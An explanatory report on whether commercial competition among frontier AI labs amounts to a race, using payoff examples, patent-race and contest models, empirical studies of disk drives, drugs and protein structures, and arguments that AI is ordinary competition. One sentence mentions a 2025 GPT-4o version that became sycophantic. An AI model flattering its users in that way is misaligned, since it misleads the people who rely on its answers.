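# When Commercial Competition in Technology Becomes a Race, and Whether Frontier AI Has Reached That Point

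## What makes a competition a race

In a technology race, coming first is worth so much more than coming second that each company gives up something it values, such as money, testing or caution, to go faster, because its rivals may do the same. Most competition between companies is ordinary competition, in which a short delay does a company only limited harm. When a carmaker brings out a better or cheaper car, it sells more of them, and a rival that responds a year later loses some sales, but neither has a reason to skip the crash tests.

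The distinction matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and are known as frontier labs. Executives, critics and politicians speak of an "AI race". If the word is accurate, each lab has a reason to cut safety work it would rather keep, because a lab that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a competitor. A lab in ordinary competition could not use that pressure to justify cutting its testing.

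### A market of 100

Two equally good companies share a market worth 100. If both work at a normal pace, each earns 50. Either can go faster at a cost of 10, for example by renting more computers or dropping some tests. If only one does so, it reaches the market first and takes the larger share. If both do, they split the market evenly again, and each keeps 40 after the extra cost.

Suppose the larger share is 55 and the smaller 45. A company that goes fast alone earns 55 but spends 10 to do so, which leaves it with 45, less than the 50 it had. If its rival goes fast, the company keeps 45 by staying slow and 40 by going fast. Since staying slow is better in both cases, both companies stay slow.

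Now suppose the split is 90 and 10. A firm that goes fast alone gets 80 instead of 50, and one that stays slow against a fast rival gets 10 instead of 40. Going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. So both go fast and each gets 40, though each would have got 50 if both had stayed slow.

| What one company keeps | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Split 55/45, going slow | 50 | 45 |
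| Split 55/45, going fast | 45 | 40 |
| Split 90/10, going slow | 50 | 10 |
| Split 90/10, going fast | 80 | 40 |

The prize spread is the difference between what the first company earns and what the second earns. It is 10 at the 55/45 split and 80 at the 90/10 split. Suppose W is the larger share, L is the smaller and c is the cost of speed. Companies moving at the same speed divide the total evenly, so each gets (W + L)/2 before any cost of speed. If its rival is slow, a company gains by going fast when W − c > (W + L)/2, or (W − L)/2 > c. If its rival is already fast, it gains by going fast when (W + L)/2 − c > L, which simplifies to the same inequality. Competition therefore becomes a race when half the prize spread exceeds the cost of speed. With a cost of 10, the split must be more unequal than 60/40.

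Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out a more general version for employees competing for promotion. They found that how much contestants invest in winning depends on the spread between the prizes, while the level of the prizes affects only whether anyone enters. A rich market is therefore not enough to start a race. Adding 500 to both shares, for example, makes them 555 and 545, and going fast is still not profitable. Multiplying the whole market by ten, however, turns the 55/45 split into 550 and 450. If speed still costs 10, going fast alone now brings 540 instead of 500, so each firm has reason to race. Fairly even market shares therefore cannot show by themselves that an industry is not in a race, because the difference in money between winning and losing has to be compared with the cost of speed.

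Game theorists call the 90/10 case a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the same structure with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) They reject this model of the race, arguing that the real payoffs are different because racing adds so much risk of catastrophe and winning is so far from certain to bring domination.

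If both companies could bind themselves to the normal pace, each would keep its 50. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would let frontier labs have time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. That follows from the arithmetic as long as every serious rival takes part.

The arithmetic omits the effect on customers. The employees in Lazear and Rosen's model produce more when they compete harder, and people who use AI may likewise gain from getting models sooner, so the two companies' combined loss of 20 is not necessarily a loss overall. Fast progress doesn't prove that companies are in a race either, because a company without rivals might also hurry in order to start earning sooner. The better test is whether a company would slow down if it were sure that its rivals would too.

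### Four conditions

Four things hold in the 90/10 example, and a race needs all of them:

1. First place pays much more than second.
2. The lead lasts or grows.
3. A company can buy speed by giving up something of value.
4. The rivals are close enough that extra speed can change their order.

A large prize spread is typical of a winner-take-all market, in which a slightly better product earns most of the revenue. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes two mechanisms that can produce such a market. With a network effect, a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. A switching cost is the money, time or stored data a customer loses by changing supplier. Where network effects are strong, a market may tip, moving from several suppliers to one or two once one of them gets ahead. Companies then compete "for the market"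 instead of "in the market", in Klemperer's terms. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a longer survey that Klemperer wrote with Joseph Farrell, lists the usual tactics as introductory offers, price wars and very low early prices. Companies that use these tactics give up profit to sign up customers faster.

Whether a competition is a race also depends on the technology. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* contrasts nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, whereas a country that is late with stealth bombers has slightly worse planes. If AI is more like the bomber, a lab two years behind still has a model to sell, though a weaker one.

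Even a very unequal split starts no race if it is soon over. Spread the market of 100 over ten years, so that it is worth 10 a year, and let the faster company take nine tenths of it for one year before the shares even out. It ends with 54 and the slower company with 46. Half the spread is then 4, well short of the cost of 10. The lead would have to last more than two and a half years to be worth buying. (A lead is how far the first company is ahead of the next, in months or in capability. The two measures can diverge, because six months may separate very similar models or very different ones.)

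Business scholars call a lasting gain from being first a first-mover advantage. Lieberman (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, holds that the advantage of being first will not last unless at least one of four conditions is met: the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, it can secure scarce resources before anyone else, its customers face switching costs, or its product has network effects. Lieberman cautions that seizing resources early seldom brings a large advantage in practice, and that technology is hard to keep proprietary where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leap ahead. Followers can also learn from the pioneer's mistakes and use the market it has built. Amazon was a follower in online bookselling, where Book Stacks Unlimited was operating about three years before Amazon opened its site.

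Some writers think a race also needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a clearly defined goal ("there is no GDP race"), and they think that for AI only a level of power sufficient for world domination could serve as one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI competition has no finish line and so is not a race. But the two companies in the 90/10 example have no finish line either, and they still waste 20 between them. A finish line makes a lead permanent, but other things can make a lead last long enough. The objection still has some force, because anyone who calls an endless competition a race has to explain what keeps the first company ahead.

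Competitors must also be able to gain speed by giving up something else. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this trade-off with a frontier lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, research into more capable models and safety research. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for capability research leaves less for service or safety. In the model, a lab that puts half its computing into capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the time only to 22.1 months. These figures depend on assumptions about how research responds to computing power, but it is plausible that doubling the computing for capability research does not halve the time.

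A company can also sacrifice commercial advantage for other goals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but if it is right, the labs do face a trade-off between speed and other goals, and at least one of them has not always chosen speed.

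Finally, extra speed must be able to change who wins. In the example, the faster company always comes first. Suppose instead that it comes first only 60 percent of the time, because luck and taste also matter. Going fast then raises a company's chance of the larger share from 50 to 60 percent. That increase is worth 10 percent of the spread of 80, or 8, which is less than the cost. A 90/10 split starts a race only if the faster company wins more than 62.5 percent of the time. Economists who study contests use the term "contest sensitivity" for how strongly a small advantage in effort or speed raises the chance of winning.

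Gan notes that at a sensitivity of zero, the winner is random regardless of arrival dates, while at a very high sensitivity the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win. In Gan's baseline, which lies between the two, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. Gan chose the baseline value so that the labs in the model would race at an assumed speed, so it is not a measurement of the AI industry. The model still shows why each lab is tempted to speed up even though the total prize is fixed. Only differences in arrival dates affect the odds, so a lab improves its chances by speeding up alone, but no lab's chances change if all of them arrive a month earlier.

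The distance between competitors matters for the same reason. If one company is so far ahead that its rival cannot catch it even at full speed, the leader gets 90 and the follower 10 whatever they do, so neither has any reason to spend 10 on going faster. Some evidence suggests that people who are behind but can still catch up take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a repeated two-player game. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead, and players were also more likely to choose it just after their opponent had.

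These findings call for caution. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of the hypotheses they had registered in advance, which concerned the level of risk and the players' own appetite for it, and the results on position come from analyses they added afterwards. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first move. The effect of the opponent's last move was much more robust. The players were also individuals in a short game, without the board, investors or possible product recalls that a company has to consider.

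### Three things called a race

Talk of "the AI race" conflates three contests with different prizes. In one, companies compete for customers and investors' money. Karpf (2026) describes this contest in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he writes that a few tech companies are in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

Companies may also try to reach a technical milestone first, such as AGI or an AI system that can do AI research. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about the late stages of AGI development turning into "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The first company to reach a milestone may not be the one that wins customers. Google developed and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Arbel and Tokson recall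 that OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

States compete for power. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America was going to win the AI race, meaning the one with China. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) called that race a competition "with no clear prize or finish line". Its stakes are military as well as economic, which changes how much risk people will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. No plausible difference in software sales would justify that, so an argument that holds for governments may fail for companies. This report is about companies' competition for customers and technical milestones, and it discusses rivalry between states only where an argument about companies depends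 on it.

Amodei uses the word in another way. A "race to the bottom" is the worry that commercial pressure will wear down safety standards. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is an attempt to make companies compete on safety, for instance by telling recruits to let the firms they turned down know which responsible practice decided their choice. Amodei adds that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so it is not a race in the sense used here. Amodei does concede a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the field.

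### Four views of frontier AI

People who disagree about whether frontier AI is a race usually disagree about one or more of the four conditions. Some see frontier AI as ordinary competition, because advances leak to rivals and customers can switch. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) supports part of that case by disputing that the industry naturally belongs to a single company. Others expect the market to settle on one or two companies, with rewards that could be large enough to make racing for incumbency sensible, as Korinek and Vipra write of the most optimistic forecasts. A third group thinks that once AI systems do the work of making better AI systems, a small lead could grow until no rival can close it. This is the one case in which *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that a company or country could lose a race outright. A fourth group thinks companies race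 mainly because each expects the rest to, so that belief in a race is enough to produce one. Arbel and Tokson describe the same loop between states.

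## Economic models of races and how they fared in past industries

The two companies sharing a market of 100 could choose only between a normal pace and a fast one. Real companies also decide how much to spend on speed. Economists have mostly studied that decision through patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it gets the exclusive right to sell it.

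### A prize for the first to finish

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race among n identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment x at the start, which sets its rate of success h(x). Its chance of finishing by time t is 1 − e^(−h(x)t), so a firm with a rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average. The first firm to finish wins a prize V, and the others get nothing. A firm's chance of finishing first is its rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

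When more rivals enter, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner. If each firm has a success rate of 0.2 per year, two firms produce their first success after two and a half years on average, compared with five years for one firm. Under a mild condition, the firms' spending cuts never cancel that gain. Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for the group, because part of the benefit it gets from spending comes from lowering its rivals' chances of winning. Where research has economies of scale at first, firms also keep entering until none expects a profit.

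In *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply to Loury's paper of the same main title, Lee and Wilde (1980) reversed his result on spending by changing one assumption. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying once any firm succeeds. The winner gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, which also had value. If the prize is worth 100 and a place in the race is worth 40, winning adds 60. More rivals reduce the value of the place to, say, 20, so winning adds 80 and each firm works faster.

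Lee and Wilde's model assumes that a company can stop paying when it loses the race, while Loury's assumes that it has already committed the money. A lab that rents computers by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's firms, and one that has already built a data centre is closer to Loury's. The models disagree about whether another entrant makes existing firms spend more or less, so theory alone cannot settle the question for AI labs.

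In both models only the winner profits. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) dropped that assumption in a model that Gilbert (2006) describes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a review of research on competition and innovation. In their model, every firm that pays for the research gets a cheaper production process and may use it, even if another firm had it first. If n firms do the research and just break even, together they spend a share 1/(nε) of the industry's sales on it, where ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent. With ε equal to 2, that share is 25 percent for two firms and 10 percent for five.

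When more firms compete, each produces less and so gains less from a cheaper process. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, firms choose how much research to do. With more firms, total research spending rises, but each firm lowers its costs by less because they are all paying to discover the same thing. This duplication wastes money, but the firms are not racing, because making the discovery first earns them nothing extra.

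### Why equal prizes can produce unequal spending

Loury's formula for the chance of winning belongs to a family that economists apply to many kinds of contests, including lawsuits and lobbying. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a competitor's chance of winning is its effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all competitors' efforts, each raised to the power r. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a formula from this family to divide profits between two firms developing a dangerous technology.

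The exponent r is the contest sensitivity. If one of two firms spends twice as much as the other, it wins 53 percent of the time when r is 0.2, 67 percent when r is 1 and 80 percent when r is 2.

To find how much firms spend, write S for the sum of the other firms' efforts, each raised to the power r. A firm that spends x expects to end up with

V · x^r / (x^r + S) − x.

It should keep adding money until one more unit of spending raises its expected prize by exactly one unit:

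V · r · x^(r−1) · S / (x^r + S)² = 1.

Identical firms spend the same amount, so S is (n − 1)x^r. Putting that into the equation reduces it to r(n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = r(n − 1)V/n².

For two rivals and a prize of 100, this comes to 25 times r.

| Contest sensitivity (r) | Each firm spends | Both together spend | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
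| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

The prize is the same in every row. At a sensitivity of 2, the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth. Above 2, the formula no longer applies, because two firms that followed it would both expect a loss.

The prize V in this formula is the prize spread, the gap between what the winner and the loser get, because a firm receives at least the loser's share either way. With a sensitivity of 1, each firm spends 20 at the 90/10 split from the earlier example, where V is 80, and 2.5 at the 55/45 split, where V is 10. As Loury described, adding rivals lowers each firm's spending but raises the total. With a prize of 100 and the same sensitivity, three firms spend about 22 each and 67 together, while ten spend 9 each and 90 together.

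High spending alone is therefore weak evidence that a prize is unusually large, because it may also mean that a small advantage is likely to decide who gets it.

### Incumbents and challengers

The firms so far have been identical, but in most industries one of them already has a product to protect. Suppose an incumbent earns 40 from its current product, and whoever invents a new product that makes the current one obsolete will earn 100. A challenger that invents it gains 100. If nobody else would have invented it, the incumbent gains only 60, because it loses the 40 it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect. If a challenger would certainly have invented it otherwise, the incumbent would have lost the 40 anyway, so it also gains 100 by inventing it first. In practice, the incumbent's gain is between 60 and 100.

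Reinganum (1983) showed that when discovery is uncertain and the new product makes the old one obsolete, the incumbent invests less than the challenger. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) had reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that the highest spender always wins and that the old product keeps some of its value. In their model, if the incumbent would earn 100 from owning both products, but only 30 if a challenger won and earned 50, the challenger will pay up to 50 for the invention and the incumbent up to 70, so the incumbent buys it and keeps its monopoly.

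German data that Gilbert cites fit both results. Czarnitzki and Kraft found that companies new to an industry invested more in research than incumbents, but incumbents spent more on licensing others' technology. Research may fail, as in Reinganum's model, whereas a licence usually goes to the highest bidder.

In 1975, the US Federal Trade Commission required Xerox to license its patents on plain-paper copiers, and by the mid-1980s Xerox's share of such machines in use had fallen from 100 percent to about 45 percent. Bresnahan found that companies with a choice tended to enter segments where their inventions would hurt other firms' profits instead of their own. Makers of coated-paper copiers, for example, moved into fast plain-paper machines, although their sales networks suited small ones. This pattern fits the replacement effect, but new technology such as the microprocessor was also changing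 the industry at the time.

An incumbent that outspends each challenger may still lose. Gilbert calculates that an incumbent investing twice as much as each of eight challengers has only a 20 percent chance of making the next breakthrough.

### Rivals who watch each other

In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, a firm that has searched for five years is no closer to finishing than one that began yesterday, so no firm can be ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues instead let firms build up experience and respond to each other's progress. They found that a follower may give up even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

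A lead of one month can end a race between two firms. Suppose a prize of 100 will go to one of them, and each must do ten months of work, at a cost of 6 a month, to have a chance of getting it. One firm is a month ahead, which gives it a 51 percent chance if both finish the work. The leader's remaining work will cost 54 and the follower's 60, so neither firm's expected prize covers its remaining costs. A month later, the leader's remaining costs have fallen to 48, which is less than its expected prize of 51, so it will finish whatever its rival does. The follower still has to spend 54 for an expected prize of 49, so it leaves. If it foresees this, it leaves at the start.

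The leader no longer needs to hurry once its rival is gone. Gilbert compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which does not need more sail as long as it can block the wind for the boats behind.

A follower has reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. In the example, finding a shortcut that let it do three months' work in one would put it a month ahead and give the other firm the worse odds. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that whether this can happen depends on how research works and on what the firms know about each other. The leader cannot speed up in time if it learns of the shortcut only after the follower has used it, so secrecy can prolong a race that would otherwise end early.

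Many races have several stages with uncertain outcomes, and the models usually predict the most effort in these races when the rivals are level. One example is a best-of-three contest in which the first firm to win two stages gets 100 and each stage is a Tullock contest with a sensitivity of 1. When each firm has won one stage, the whole prize depends on the last, so each spends 25 and has an expected gain of 25 after subtracting that spending.

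After a single win, the leader has 75 at stake in the next stage, because it gets 100 by winning and drops back to a position worth 25 by losing. The follower has only 25 at stake, since winning merely draws it level. Working backwards in this way gives the following amounts, rounded to whole numbers:

| Position | Leader spends | Follower spends |
|---|---|---|
| No stage won yet | 16 | 16 |
| One firm ahead by a stage | 14 | 5 |
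| One stage each | 25 | 25 |

Winning the first stage raises a firm's chance of winning the prize from 50 to about 88 percent. If both firms kept spending equally, the chance would be 75 percent, so the other 13 points or so come from the follower cutting its spending. Harris and Vickers (1987), among others, studied races with uncertain stages. In these models a follower can catch up with or even overtake the leader, but the leader is more likely to win.

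Doraszelski (2003) showed that this pattern is not general. In his model, a firm's accumulated knowledge gives it a chance of success even when it spends little, so a leader can rely on its past work while the follower spends more to catch up. If knowledge has diminishing returns, the follower always outspends the leader. If it has increasing returns, the follower tries to catch up only once it has built up enough knowledge of its own. The rivals do not always compete hardest when they are level. Most of these results come from numerical simulations, but they make it unsafe to assume that a technical lead will grow just because research builds on earlier research.

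### Disk drives and high-end computers

The computer disk drive industry seemed a promising place to look for a race because the most advanced drives earned much higher profit margins than the rest and many manufacturers left the industry. Lerner (1997), whose study Gilbert describes, followed manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 and measured how advanced a drive was by its storage density. He recorded whether each firm introduced a denser drive than it had sold before, how large the improvement was and how long it took.

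On all three measures, the most innovative firms were those whose best drive had 25 to 74 percent of the density of the industry's best. The leader was less likely to release a better drive, made smaller improvements when it did, and took longer. The number of competitors did not affect the pace of improvement.

Lerner read these results as evidence against the idea that leaders invest more to shut out their rivals. Disk drive makers that fell slightly behind did not give up, and they behaved more like Reinganum's challengers than like the follower who drops out.

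Gilbert doubts that the evidence settles the matter. A firm halfway to the frontier can improve more easily than one already there, and a firm far enough ahead may keep its lead for some time without investing as much as its rivals. Lerner also did not run the more direct test of whether the leader in one year tended to remain the leader later. It is less surprising that the number of competitors had no effect, because there were so many disk drive manufacturers that one more would hardly have changed any firm's odds.

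Khanna (1995), in *Racing behavior*, examined high-end computers, an industry in which it is hard to measure who is ahead. Iansiti and Khanna (1995), in their history of mainframes, *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities*, found that customers saw performance improve gradually while the components underneath changed abruptly. New technical concepts often made a firm's existing skills obsolete, even though customers' needs and the basic design stayed the same. A lead in performance can look safer than it is, because the knowledge that produced it may not help with the next component.

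### Drug discovery

Drug companies rely on patents more than most companies do, so one might expect their research to resemble the patent races of economic theory. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested this in *Racing to Invest?*, using internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies. The Sloan Foundation and four pharmaceutical companies funded the study.

In a winner-take-all race, companies should react to each other's spending, and one company's discovery should leave less for the others to find. Cockburn and Henderson found little evidence of either. After they accounted for events that affected every company, one company's research investment was only weakly related to another's. A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which they interpret as a sign that companies learn from each other's results.

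Research can remain open to followers while most of the money goes to the companies that came first, as happened with ACE inhibitors, which treat high blood pressure. In a related study that Gilbert summarises, Cockburn and Henderson note that Squibb patented the first such drug in 1977, and that nine companies patented others over the next eight years. A discovery by one company tended to raise the others' research spending. Yet in 1990 Squibb and Merck, the first two innovators, still had 90 percent of US sales. Evidence that rivals keep catching up technically therefore does not show that the prize spread is small.

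The weak link between companies' investments is weaker evidence against racing than it looks. Gilbert points out that Cockburn and Henderson may have observed companies that had already adjusted to each other and so had no reason to react further. Cockburn and Henderson do not rule out strategic behaviour, because they say it can produce almost any pattern of spending. They conclude only that the more extreme models of wasteful racing probably describe drug discovery badly.

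### Protein structures

Academic science has provided a clearer test of whether competitors give up quality for speed. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Several teams may be working on the same protein without knowing it. The archive records dates and objective measures of the quality of each team's work, such as resolution, the smallest distance distinguishable in the experimental data.

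*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with a model of how scientists decide when to publish. A scientist can improve a result by working on it for longer, but each extra month increases the risk that another team will publish first. Because promising projects attract more teams, the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

To test this, Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or about 60 percent, more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished the 90th-percentile structures more than two months faster, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

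Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results. They also looked at government-funded structural genomics teams, whose task was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these teams' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with over 80 percent of other teams' structures. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the structural genomics teams should have had the same trouble with important proteins, but the link between importance and lower quality was weaker for them. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also expected to work faster and make fewer checks when Hill and Stein described a project as more competitive.

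Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that the later work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

In scientific races, the reward for coming first was modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had finished before the winner's result became public. Losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than winning ones, or 44 percent of the two papers' total. The split also depended on the labs' reputations. A little-known lab that beat a prominent one got 46 percent of the citations, while a prominent lab that beat a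 little-known one got 65 percent.

The scientists overestimated both the risk of losing a race and the penalty for losing. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 of them, who on average put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, when the archive's data implied 3 percent. They also expected a losing paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, a split of about 71 to 29, but the actual split was 56 to 44. With the market of 100 and the cost of 10 assumed earlier, the expected split would start a race and the actual one would not. This comparison is rough, because citations are not profits and nobody has measured the cost of speed in the same units. Still, competitors act on the difference they expect between first and second place, so a race can start even when the actual difference is small.

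Of these cases, the competition over protein structures is the clearest example of racing in the sense used here, because the scientists gave up something they valued for speed. However, they were competing for credit rather than customers. A company that releases a poor product may lose sales or face lawsuits, so it would have more reason to be careful than a scientist publishing a low-resolution structure.

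### Repeated prizes and shared harm

Most patent-race models end with a single discovery, but disk-drive makers competed over one generation of drives after another. Reinganum (1985) extended her model to a series of inventions, each making the last obsolete. The winner of each round becomes the incumbent and then invests less than any challenger, so the lead tends to change hands. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a model with several product generations on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, with more mixed results. It found evidence that small firms market their inventions themselves when they pioneer a new generation but license them to others in a mature one, where the leaders tend to stay ahead.

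A series of prizes can make racing less attractive because a company that loses one round can try again in the next, but it can make racing more attractive if winning one round improves a company's chances in all the later ones. For frontier AI, the effect depends largely on whether having a better model helps a company build the next one.

The classic models, from Loury to Harris and Vickers, also leave out harm that falls on every competitor. A firm that hurries in those models risks its own money and its rivals' chances of winning, but it cannot cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. Fudenberg and Koh note this omission in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) and add such a harm to a race between two firms.

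## The view that frontier AI is ordinary competition

People who regard frontier AI as ordinary competition doubt that it meets the first two of the four conditions for a race. They expect the best model to earn only somewhat more than the next best, and no company to stay ahead for long.

Goldstein and Salib set out the economic case in the most detail. They respond to legal scholars, chiefly Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a frontier model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap, just as railway track was expensive to lay but one more passenger cost almost nothing to carry. If AI works the same way, the company with the most customers can spread its training costs over more of them and charge less than anyone else, so an early lead would be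 well worth racing for.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion and serving ChatGPT's users perhaps $5 billion, while OpenAI was on course for more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. Several companies can afford those costs. The frontier labs still lose money, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to heavy spending on research and growth. That spending weakens their comparison, because a lab has to keep paying for research to stay at the frontier, in addition to the cost of any single training run.

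### Why following is cheap

Their main argument is that a company can follow the leaders at a fraction of the cost. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. Goldstein and Salib cite another Epoch estimate, that the cost of the largest training runs doubles every eight months. Suppose today's best model cost $1 billion. At those rates, the best model from eight months ago cost $500 million, and matching it today would cost $250 million. Matching the best model from 16 months ago would cost about $63 million.

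Performance also rises slowly with computing power, following a power law. If performance were proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.1, for example, doubling performance would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. A company could therefore come close to the leader with much less computing power. With a tenth as much, it would reach 79 percent of the leader's performance.

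Goldstein and Salib's favourite example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price. At Epoch's rate, the cost would have fallen from $100 million to about $16 million in the 21 months between the two models, so either DeepSeek was unusually efficient or the two figures cover different things.

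If catching up is this cheap, a lab can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no free model can do yet, and only for a short time. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a world in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months. In that world, the first railway would have had competitors within a few years.

A Google engineer reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo in April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, published the leaked text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau. "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a company from its competitors. Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA. He wrote that developers of these models were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable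 numbers in a model) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they asked. Three years later, the memo looks half right. Open models have kept improving, but Goldstein and Salib still place them about six months behind the frontier. OpenAI's revenue has also grown enormously, though the company may have no moat.

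Many companies can cheaply build a model nearly as good as the leader's, but customers may not buy it. If most customers want the best model available, a model with 79 percent of the leader's performance could bring in far less than 79 percent of the leader's revenue, so the argument also depends on how customers behave.

### User data and temporary profits

Network effects could still tip the market toward one company if having more users lets it collect more conversations, train a better model on them and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this loop matters much. Each extra conversation improves a model less than the last, and training too heavily on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

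Labs also now rely more on reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This works best in subjects like mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A lab needs good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, which its engineers can build without customers.

Goldstein and Salib allow for an exception in work such as an electrician's, which a model might have to learn by watching real jobs on video and directing a person doing the work. Even then, they doubt that the amount of data would be the bottleneck. The exception could still be large, since much of the work that labs hope to automate has no set of correct answers to check a model's output against.

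They add that AI models differ in ways that matter to customers. Some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while the other is better at mathematics. Customers might keep paying for both, even if one were better on average.

Goldstein and Salib want competition to leave companies some profit. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work on how innovation drives growth won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2025. A company without competitors has little need to improve its product, and one with too many cannot earn back what it spends on improvements. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the best level of competition between these extremes. Roughly four labs can earn extra profits on their newest models, but followers compete those profits away within months, so the labs have to innovate again.

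Goldstein and Salib also imagine a future in which AI companies are huge but not very profitable. The world economy grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1 percent, as in American grocery stores, so each earns $100 billion. A company that sold a tenth more than its rival would earn only $10 billion more, on sales of $11 trillion. Goldstein and Salib offer this as one possibility among many, but it shows how a vast market could have a small prize spread.

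### From countries to companies

Arbel and Tokson, like Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, make arguments about countries, and some of these apply to companies better than others.

Arbel and Tokson's argument that an AI race has no finish line changes the most when applied to companies instead of countries. They argue that a country could win an AI arms race for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. Companies have none of these options, so a permanent victory is even harder for them. However, a company can lose permanently by running out of money, which rarely happens to countries. A lab that depends on investors may feel it has to be ahead by its next fundraising round, even if the technology has no end point.

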